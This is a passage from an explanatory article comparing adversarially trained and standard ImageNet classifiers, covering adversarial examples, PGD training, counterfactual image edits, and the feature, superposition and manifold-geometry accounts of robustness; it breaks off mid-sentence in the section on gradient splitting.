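# Adversarially trained and standard ImageNet classifiers under counterfactual image editing

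## Classifiers, adversarial training and counterfactual edits

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as tiger, volcano and race car. Such networks are usually trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. If a network is trained in the ordinary way, someone who has its weights can alter a photograph too slightly for any person to notice and still get a different, confident answer. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way, removes much of this weakness.

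An image edit that changes a standard classifier's prediction can be invisible. Changing the prediction of an adversarially trained (robust) classifier usually requires a visible edit, which often makes the image look more like the target class. For example, editing a picture of a cougar so that it is classified as a cheetah adds spots. Researchers disagree about why this happens and about how closely a robust classifier's categories match people's.

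### From pixels to an answer

A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, which makes 150,528 input numbers. Image files usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, where adjacent brightness levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039.

From these inputs the network computes one score per category, and the softmax then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest score is the network's answer, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a margin of 5 means high model confidence, with the top category given about 148 times the probability of the runner-up.

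Anyone with the weights can also compute a gradient, which measures how fast a score would rise or fall if some quantity changed slightly. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier's answer changes but the image's true class does not. The attacker works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

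Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, whereas early explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. This increase grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

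As an invented example, suppose that the lead of the top category over the runner-up is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and that this lead is 5 for some photograph. If an attacker shifts each input by ε against the sign of its weight, the lead falls by 0.01 × 150,528 × ε, or about 1,505ε, ignoring pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright. The lead reaches zero when ε = 5/1505, or about 0.0033, and any larger shift changes the predicted category. This threshold is less than one brightness level (1/255, or about 0.0039). An image file can store only whole levels, but a shift of one level lowers the lead by 5.9, which is more than enough to change the prediction.

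Such a small change to each input is enough mainly because there are so many inputs. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 greyscale images, has only 784. With the same weights and the same lead, each input would have to move by 0.64, most of the way from black to white. The direction of each change matters just as much. If each of the 150,528 inputs changes by 0.0033 with a random sign, the changes nearly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.013 instead of 5. This is why a standard classifier can cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail against a much fainter pattern computed to fool it.

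For real networks, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step attack based on the same principle, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) with respect to the pixels, then shifts each pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. On an ImageNet photograph, ε = 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google network of the time. On that network's input scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than the precision of its inputs.

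One part of the linear account has failed a direct test. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they compute different linear functions in different regions of input space. Goodfellow's argument assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the networks were markedly less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. This rules out the literal version of the account. But many small changes to the input can still effectively add up to a large change in the score, since the slopes can vary along the way and still move the score mostly in one direction.

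### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

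Here δ is the change to the image and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is training on the results of that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which under an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the training image.
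2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every input by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget: wherever an input has strayed more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the altered image, keeping the original label.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sgn ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)), where Π is the projection. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change back to length ε if it is longer.

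For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten categories, adversarial training used seven steps of two brightness levels each, with ε at eight levels. These steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update, which makes training slow. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10; robust ImageNet models came later.

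Mądry and colleagues tested whether a short run of PGD finds something close to the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The choice of attack during training also matters a lot. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method at large ε, it overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Training with random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step adversarial examples, against 17.9% for a network trained on such examples.

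The linear example also shows how the new objective constrains the weights. For a linear model, the worst-case lead is the ordinary lead minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1,505 in the example, so at ε = 4/255, a common limit for ImageNet, the attacker can reduce a lead of 5 by 23.6. Shrinking all the weights does not help, because the lead shrinks with them. The model has to rely on patterns that differ between the classes by more than ε can cancel. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call these robust features, as opposed to non-robust ones, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

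### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a small, realistic change to an image, meant to change a classifier's answer to a chosen target class. Researchers use such edits mainly to explain classifiers. If changing the feathers on a jay's head makes the network classify it as a bulbul, those feathers probably mattered to the answer. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, ask that the change be semantically meaningful and minimal.

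Counterfactual editing can be written as the same optimisation problem as a targeted adversarial attack. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) start from an image x₀ and a target class k, and look for the image x within distance ε of x₀ that maximises log p(k | x), the log-probability of the target. Nothing in the formula refers to what the picture shows. They ran this search on three versions of the 50-layer ResNet-50. On the standard version, it reached high confidence in the target class without adding anything recognisable, whereas on the two robust versions it had to add visible features of that class to do so.

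A successful counterfactual edit therefore differs from an adversarial example in that it changes the true class of the picture. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald et al., 2023) makes the same distinction. If an edit changes the classifier's answer from cheetah to leopard, it is a true counterfactual when any competent viewer would now call the animal a leopard, and an adversarial example when the animal is still plainly a cheetah. An edit can also change the true class without changing the classifier's answer, so that people would say leopard but the classifier still answers cheetah.

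Checking whether an edit is visible is a poor substitute for this test. Boreiko and colleagues found that watermarks pushed a robust classifier towards "Granny Smith" because the training photographs of that apple were biased towards containing watermarks. A watermark is easy to see, but it does not turn anything into an apple. The edit is useful because it exposes a fault in the classifier, but by the test above it counts as an adversarial example.

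Human judges are slow to apply the test and seldom unanimous, so most studies use automatic measures instead. Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine-learning researchers edits of 94 images, all made with a robust model. For edits under an ℓ2 budget, the participants saw meaningful features of the target class in 64.0% of their judgements but found the image realistic in only 33.8%. Adding such features is also easier than changing the class, since a bird can gain a few features of another species without becoming a member of it.

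### Measuring an edit

The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier under study assigns to the target class. Some papers call it validity, and Väth and colleagues call it target accuracy. When an edit fails, the classifier may keep its original prediction or switch to a third class. The flip rate includes both adversarial examples and true counterfactuals, and it depends heavily on the editing method. For edits between zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), Sobieski and colleagues list flip rates from 47.0% to 99.7% across methods. Flip rates are therefore useful for comparing classifiers only if the editing procedure is the same.

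Second-classifier agreement is the share of edited images that a different classifier also assigns to the target class. Väth and colleagues, who use several such classifiers, call it oracle target accuracy and offer it as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a human judge. It can overstate how much the picture has changed, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. In Goodfellow's MNIST experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples built against its adversarially trained counterpart. Agreement can also understate the change when the second classifier is weak, since one with 58% accuracy mislabels about four in ten unedited photographs.

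LPIPS measures how far an edited image is from its original. It passes both images through a trained network and compares their internal activations patch by patch, which tracks perceived difference better than comparing pixels does. A low value means the two images look alike. This is desirable in a counterfactual, but adversarial examples also have low values.

FID compares two sets of images rather than two single images. It measures the distance between the distributions of features that a trained network called Inception extracts from each set, and researchers read a low value as a sign of realism. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a method that changed nothing would score very well, so they also measured edits that started from images outside the ImageNet distribution. FID values from different papers are not comparable. For the same editing method, Väth and colleagues report averages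 between 0.8 and 3.2 depending on the classifier, while Sobieski and colleagues report 33 to 47. Väth and colleagues used a reduced set of 64 features, and the score is also sensitive to the number of images.

### Which robust models

"Madry-style" is a loose label, and in work on counterfactual edits it can mean at least two different networks.

One adversarially trained classifier is the ResNet-50 in MadryLab's *robustness package*, a software library released in 2019 by students in Aleksander Mądry's group. It was trained against ℓ2 changes of length ε = 3, or about two brightness levels per input if spread evenly. MadryLab gives its accuracy as 57.9% on unaltered images and 35.1% under a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 3. The standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and 0.1% on the same tests, and its accuracy is only 3.0% even at ε = 0.5, a third of a brightness level per input. The group did not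 tune the training settings for robustness and expected that tuning would add a few points. It has since published many more checkpoints, with ℓ2 budgets as small as 0.01, in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), so the lab's name alone does not identify the model a paper used.

Boreiko and colleagues made the other network by fine-tuning the first, an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 from MadryLab, to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a multiple-norm model of this kind under the name MNR-RN50, and Väth and colleagues label it "Madry". Väth and colleagues list its accuracy as 57.9%, but Boreiko and colleagues report that figure for the original model and 57.5% for the fine-tuned one. The difference in accuracy is trivial, but it matters which model was used because the fine-tuning changed the edits. Under most of the budgets that Boreiko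 and colleagues tried, the fine-tuned model gave better FID scores than the original.

The ℓ2 edits had a budget of ε = 12, four times the budget that MadryLab used in training. Adversarial training does not directly train a classifier on images that far from the originals, so a robust classifier's response to a visible edit is a by-product of what it learned close to the training images.

Both ResNets are weak by current standards. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four newer robust models, all trained with three-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best two were ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, each with nearly 200 million parameters. They scored 78.8% and 79.7% on unaltered images, and 60.1% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. These figures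 come from a sample of 1,000 images, so the attacked accuracies have a margin of error of about three points either way, and the order of the two models is uncertain. Both are clearly more robust than the older generation. Under a 100-step PGD attack at the same budget, ConvNeXt-L kept 61.7% and Swin-L 63.9%, compared with 33.4% for MadryLab's ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50.

| Model | Trained against | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Source |
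|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | nothing | 76.1% | 0.1% (ℓ2, ε = 3, PGD) | MadryLab |
| ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 35.1% (ℓ2, ε = 3, PGD) | MadryLab |
| ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | 33.4% (ℓ∞, ε = 4/255, PGD) | MadryLab |
| Multiple-norm ResNet-50 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 57.5% | 44.6% (ℓ2, ε = 2) | Boreiko and colleagues |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% (ℓ∞, ε = 4/255, AutoAttack) | Reznik and colleagues |
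| Robust Swin-L | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% (ℓ∞, ε = 4/255, AutoAttack) | Reznik and colleagues |

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such models, had 30 entries for ImageNet at this budget when *VanillaBench* (2026) used it. Reznik and colleagues took the 24 highest-ranked entries as of February 2025 and excluded seven that were identical or closely related to their own models, including three built directly on the ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L checkpoints. They also evaluated the other 17 and still describe their main four as state of the art.

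Väth and colleagues compare their robust ResNet-50, an older architecture with 25 million parameters, with a standard ConvNeXt-L and a standard Swin-L, which have accuracies of 87.8% and 87.3%. Those networks differ from the ResNet in size, architecture and accuracy as well as in robustness, and any of these differences could affect how an edited image turns out. Robust versions of ConvNeXt and Swin now exist and would be a closer match for the standard ones.

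## The view that robust models rely on features people can see

Robust classifiers may need visible edits because they rely on patterns people can see. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice, and a faint edit can reverse those. A robust classifier has to rely on patterns too large for the attacker to cancel. If those are the ones people can see, changing its answer takes a visible edit.

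Tsipras and colleagues made this argument precise with an artificial classification problem. A largely overlapping group at MIT then tested it on photographs.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the artificial problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x₍d+1₎ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

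Here x₁ stands for a visible feature that is usually right, and the other numbers stand for faint patterns.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03, and that p = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone matches it only 95% of the time, so a learner trained only for accuracy will rely mostly on the weak features.

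An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. The mean of their average then moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. Changing the sign of x₁ would take a shift of more than 1, about 17 times this limit, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under the attack.

Unlike Goodfellow's linear account, this one requires the weak features to carry information about the class. The attack shifts these features to exactly the distribution they would have in the other class, so it works even if the classifier weighs them correctly.

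Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict affects every classifier for this problem, linear or not. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The proof compares error rates. Let a be the classifier's error rate when x₁ agrees with the label, and b its error rate when x₁ disagrees. The ordinary error is then pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. Now the attacker makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class:

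1. If x₁ was right, which has probability p, the input now looks like an unattacked member of the opposite class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier gives the true label only if it would have made an error on such an input, so it is right at rate b.
2. If x₁ was wrong, the input looks like a member of the opposite class whose x₁ is right. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right at rate a.

Accuracy under attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. Because p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error, which gives the bound. More training data would not help, since the same limit applies even when the distribution is fully known.

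Adversarial training solves this problem by giving the weak features zero weight. In a linear classifier, a weak feature with weight w adds ηw to the lead of the correct class on average, but it also lets the attacker subtract at least 2ηw, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. If η is at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 features) and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p in both cases.

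The same pattern appeared in a linear classifier that separated handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it ignored pixels below a certain correlation. This is easy to check in a linear model because each pixel is a feature, but nobody can list the features of a deep network in the same way.

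### Two altered training sets

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, got around this by changing the training images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of ±1, the feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is clearly positive, and robustly useful if the expectation is still positive when an attacker chooses the worst change δ within the budget:

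E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful non-robust feature, or non-robust feature for short, passes the first test but fails the second. The definition depends on the size of a pixel change and does not involve human vision. It becomes a theory of visible features only if we also assume that people can see most patterns that are too large for the attacker to reverse.

The first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took another image at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of a robust network. They gave the altered image the training image's label. The altered image should contain the patterns that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random image is unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these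 "robustified" images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, unaltered | Under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
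| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows have similar accuracy on unaltered images but very different accuracy under attack. Neither was adversarially trained, so the difference came from their training images. But training on the robustified images recovered only part of the robustness of the network used to make them, so either the filter is crude or adversarial training does more than select features.

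In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image as that class. The new labels matched only the faint patterns, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It was 87.9% accurate on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

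A second version used a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the label of the next. A network that learned to classify these images by their visible content would consistently give the wrong answer on the test set, for example by calling every dog a cat. The network trained on this version still correctly classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% of Restricted ImageNet images, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

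This would also explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on the ordinary test set.

### Pictures drawn by robust classifiers

If a robust classifier relies on visible features, then editing an image to raise the classifier's score for a class should make the image look like that class. Tsipras and colleagues searched for the image with the highest loss within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from a Restricted ImageNet photograph, though they had trained their robust network on changes of at most 1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a distance of 40 changes each color value by about 26 brightness levels, compared with 0.7 for a distance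 of 1. The images found using robust networks could often pass for members of another class, while those found using a standard network and the same distance limit looked like noisy copies of the original.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same method to generate pictures. They drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of one class, then used projected gradient descent to change the image so that a robust ResNet-50 gave it a higher score for that class. The classifier, which had never been trained to generate images and was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, could also fill in missing parts of a photograph and turn sketches into realistic-looking animals.

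These pictures do well on one automatic measure and badly on another. The Inception Score is high when the Inception network classifies a varied set of images confidently. The generated ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real training photographs. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which can also affect Inception and make it overconfident. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures have recognisable content, and the samples themselves are better evidence.

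Robust models may also rely on visible features that are not part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues found that ℓ∞-robust classifiers trained only to distinguish horses from zebras could rely on the background, and edits made with these classifiers did not turn one animal into the other.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked at the last hidden layer instead of the class scores. They took two photographs and changed the first until its activations nearly matched those of the second. The changed photograph came to look like the second with a robust ResNet-50, but still looked like the first with a standard one. The robust network gave the same result for classes it had never trained on.

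They then limited how far the pixels could move. A small change was enough for a close match in the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than the training budget. This is stronger evidence than the generated pictures, which show that visible features are enough to move a robust network's activations. The limited search suggests that small changes are not enough.

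Engstrom and colleagues also edited images to raise single activations in the last hidden layer. In the robust network, raising one activation added stripes to whatever image they started from, and raising another added red limbs. In the standard network, the resulting images were usually meaningless to a viewer.

These demonstrations date from 2018 and 2019 and used ResNets that are far behind current models. They show that adversarial training changed those networks' features, but not how far the same holds for robust ConvNeXt and Swin models. The geometric view in the next section offers another explanation of why a robust network's gradients look like parts of objects.

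### The 2019 debate

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, together with their replies.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned whether the mislabelled images contained only faint patterns. When the labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so an attack that makes an image even slightly more cat-like creates a weak link between cat features and the label "cat". Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the original result than Goh's comparison implies. On the fixed-rule images, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below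 chance. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result stands, and the feature view should rest on that result.

Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations may not matter. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set. The wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the new network partly recovers what the first had learned.

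Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* but say that it supports their argument. If the first network's adversarial examples had used only patterns that are useless on real photographs, the second network would have learned those patterns and failed the test. They also suggest how Wallace's network could have learned from visible content. If the first network labelled a horse on a green background a frog, the second network would still learn from that error that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. In the fixed-rule set, learning from visible content leads to the wrong answer, so Wallace's finding does not explain the result of that experiment.

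Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also exist without any useful features. The method looks for an image that the target network assigns to the wrong class while ten other networks, trained on the same data, still classify it correctly. If x is the image, y its true class and t the target class, the attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

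where f is the target network and the fᵢ are the other ten. Under an ℓ2 budget, these attacks fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, but they carried over to a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, accuracy on the ordinary test set was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for ordinary attacks.

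Nakkiran also built a problem with no faint patterns to learn. The images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet-18 had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the overfitting caused the weakness.

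The MIT group replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that removing other faults will therefore not remove the problem. This matches their experiments, though not their title. They added that the fixed-rule networks had learned the faint patterns in preference to the visible ones, but Nakkiran's figures suggest that this depends on the attack. With ordinary ℓ2 attacks, the new network followed the faint pattern on 33.2% of test images and the visible content on 27.3%. With ℓ∞ attacks, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

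*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows Nakkiran in separating attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. An invisible edit that fools a standard classifier may therefore have changed a pattern that really predicts the target class, or it may have exploited a quirk of that one network. Adversarial training penalises both, so a robust network's resistance to an edit does not prove that its standard counterpart relied on a useful faint pattern.

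### Whether faint patterns help with other tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt training images from robust and from standard networks. They trained networks on these images with labels and by three methods that use no labels: matching different crops of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise with a diffusion model. To compare the results, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

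On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.307 for images rebuilt from a standard one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, training on images rebuilt from a standard network gave 0.645 of the usual accuracy with labels but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Images rebuilt from a robust network gave 0.880 and 0.861. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between the four training methods.

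Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The features they extracted from networks trained with labels worked best for that kind of training, which might be expected given their source. But features extracted from networks trained without labels transferred poorly too.

This result weakens the feature view less than the paper's title suggests. The view is about classifiers, which are trained to predict labels, and the faint patterns are useful for that. The result does count against the stronger claim that faint patterns are as informative as visible ones and that people merely happen to miss them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) comes close to that claim when it attributes the difference to the limits of human perception or cognition. The result strengthens the part of the view about robust classifiers,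 since the features they use help in all four kinds of training.

Li and colleagues used AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to test networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images, and in one case accuracy fell to 12.4%. A 1,000-step PGD attack at the same budget reduced it to 14.4%, so AutoAttack's greater strength accounts for only two points of the loss. Networks trained on robustified images without labels had almost no resistance to attack. Visible features in the training data are evidently not enough to make a network robust, and a full explanation has to include what adversarial training does to the network itself.

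*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical scans, where a robust network's saliency maps (which mark the pixels that most affect its answer) follow the anatomy more closely than a standard network's. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard classifiers on unaltered photographs, and identifies a set of test images on which robust models do better. If that explanation is right, standard classifiers depend on faint patterns even without an attack. Such a set would not be enough to show this, because any two classifiers that make different errors will each be right on some images that the other gets wrong.

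### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of how they store features. A layer with n activations can represent more than n features if few of them are present in any one image, which is called superposition. The features then correspond to directions that are not all at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an attacker can add a little of many unrelated features that each overlap with the one under attack, and the effects add up.

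In a small model that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the models they compared in detail, interference was about twice as strong without adversarial training as with it.

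For ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that Madry Lab had trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that an attack works through many small overlaps between features, though any unusual image might activate extra entries in a dictionary learned from ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, so they do not claim that it is the only cause of vulnerability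 to attacks.

Both accounts predict that a robust classifier needs a visible edit to change its output, but they differ about standard classifiers. On the feature view, a standard classifier responds to faint patterns in photographs that robust classifiers ignore. On the superposition view, it may detect the same stripes as a robust classifier, but an attacker can trigger its stripe detector without drawing any stripes. The fixed-rule experiment is the hardest result for the superposition view to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right, but their experiments do not test this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) compares the two views more directly, using artificial data with a few strong robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones. Because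 the features are known in advance, researchers can check which of them a network has learned.

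## The view that resistance comes from the geometry of the decision boundary

A robust classifier might need visible edits to change its prediction even if its concepts are no better than a standard classifier's. Researchers use the term image manifold for the thin subset of all possible pixel arrays that look like plausible images. Darkening an animal's coat keeps a photograph on the manifold because the result is still plausible, while adding faint static moves it off.

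On the geometric view, robust and standard classifiers respond in much the same way to changes that stay on the manifold of plausible images. A standard classifier also responds steeply to changes that leave the manifold, so a tiny implausible change can flip its answer. Adversarial training flattens the response to these off-manifold changes. The shortest path to another class then runs through plausible images, so people can see the change, as when a cougar becomes a cheetah.

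### A two-direction example

Suppose an image can change in only two perpendicular directions, u and v. Moving along u keeps the image on the manifold, while moving along v takes it off. Every real photograph has v = 0. The classifier's score for the target class is a·u + b·v, and its prediction flips once this score has risen by 1. The shortest change that flips the prediction follows the gradient (a, b) and has length 1/√(a² + b²).

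| Classifier | a | b | Length of shortest flip | Part along u | Part along v | Length using u alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.0990 | 1 |
| Robust | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.099 | 1 |

An attacker who can move in any direction has to go ten times as far to flip the robust classifier as to flip the standard one, and nearly all of that change is along u, so it looks like a realistic edit. An editor who can only move along u has to go a distance of 1 to flip either classifier, so the robust one is no more resistant to realistic edits. In its pure form, the geometric view therefore predicts that the two kinds of classifier will flip equally often when the editing method keeps images realistic. This prediction can be checked against measured flip rates.

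The example also suggests why adversarial training would lower b but not a. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can reduce the lead of the correct class by ε√(a² + b²), so lowering either one weakens the attack. Lowering b doesn't reduce accuracy, because real photographs have v = 0, but lowering a shrinks the lead that separates the classes. Standard training includes no images with nonzero v, so the data don't push b towards zero.

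### Splitting the gradient

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extended this idea to real networks. Near a photograph x, they approximate the manifold by a flat space, the tangent space, and write Pₓ for the projection of a pixel change onto it. The projected gradient Pₓ∇f(x) is the on-manifold part, and the rest is the off-manifold part. The off-manifold share of the gradient is

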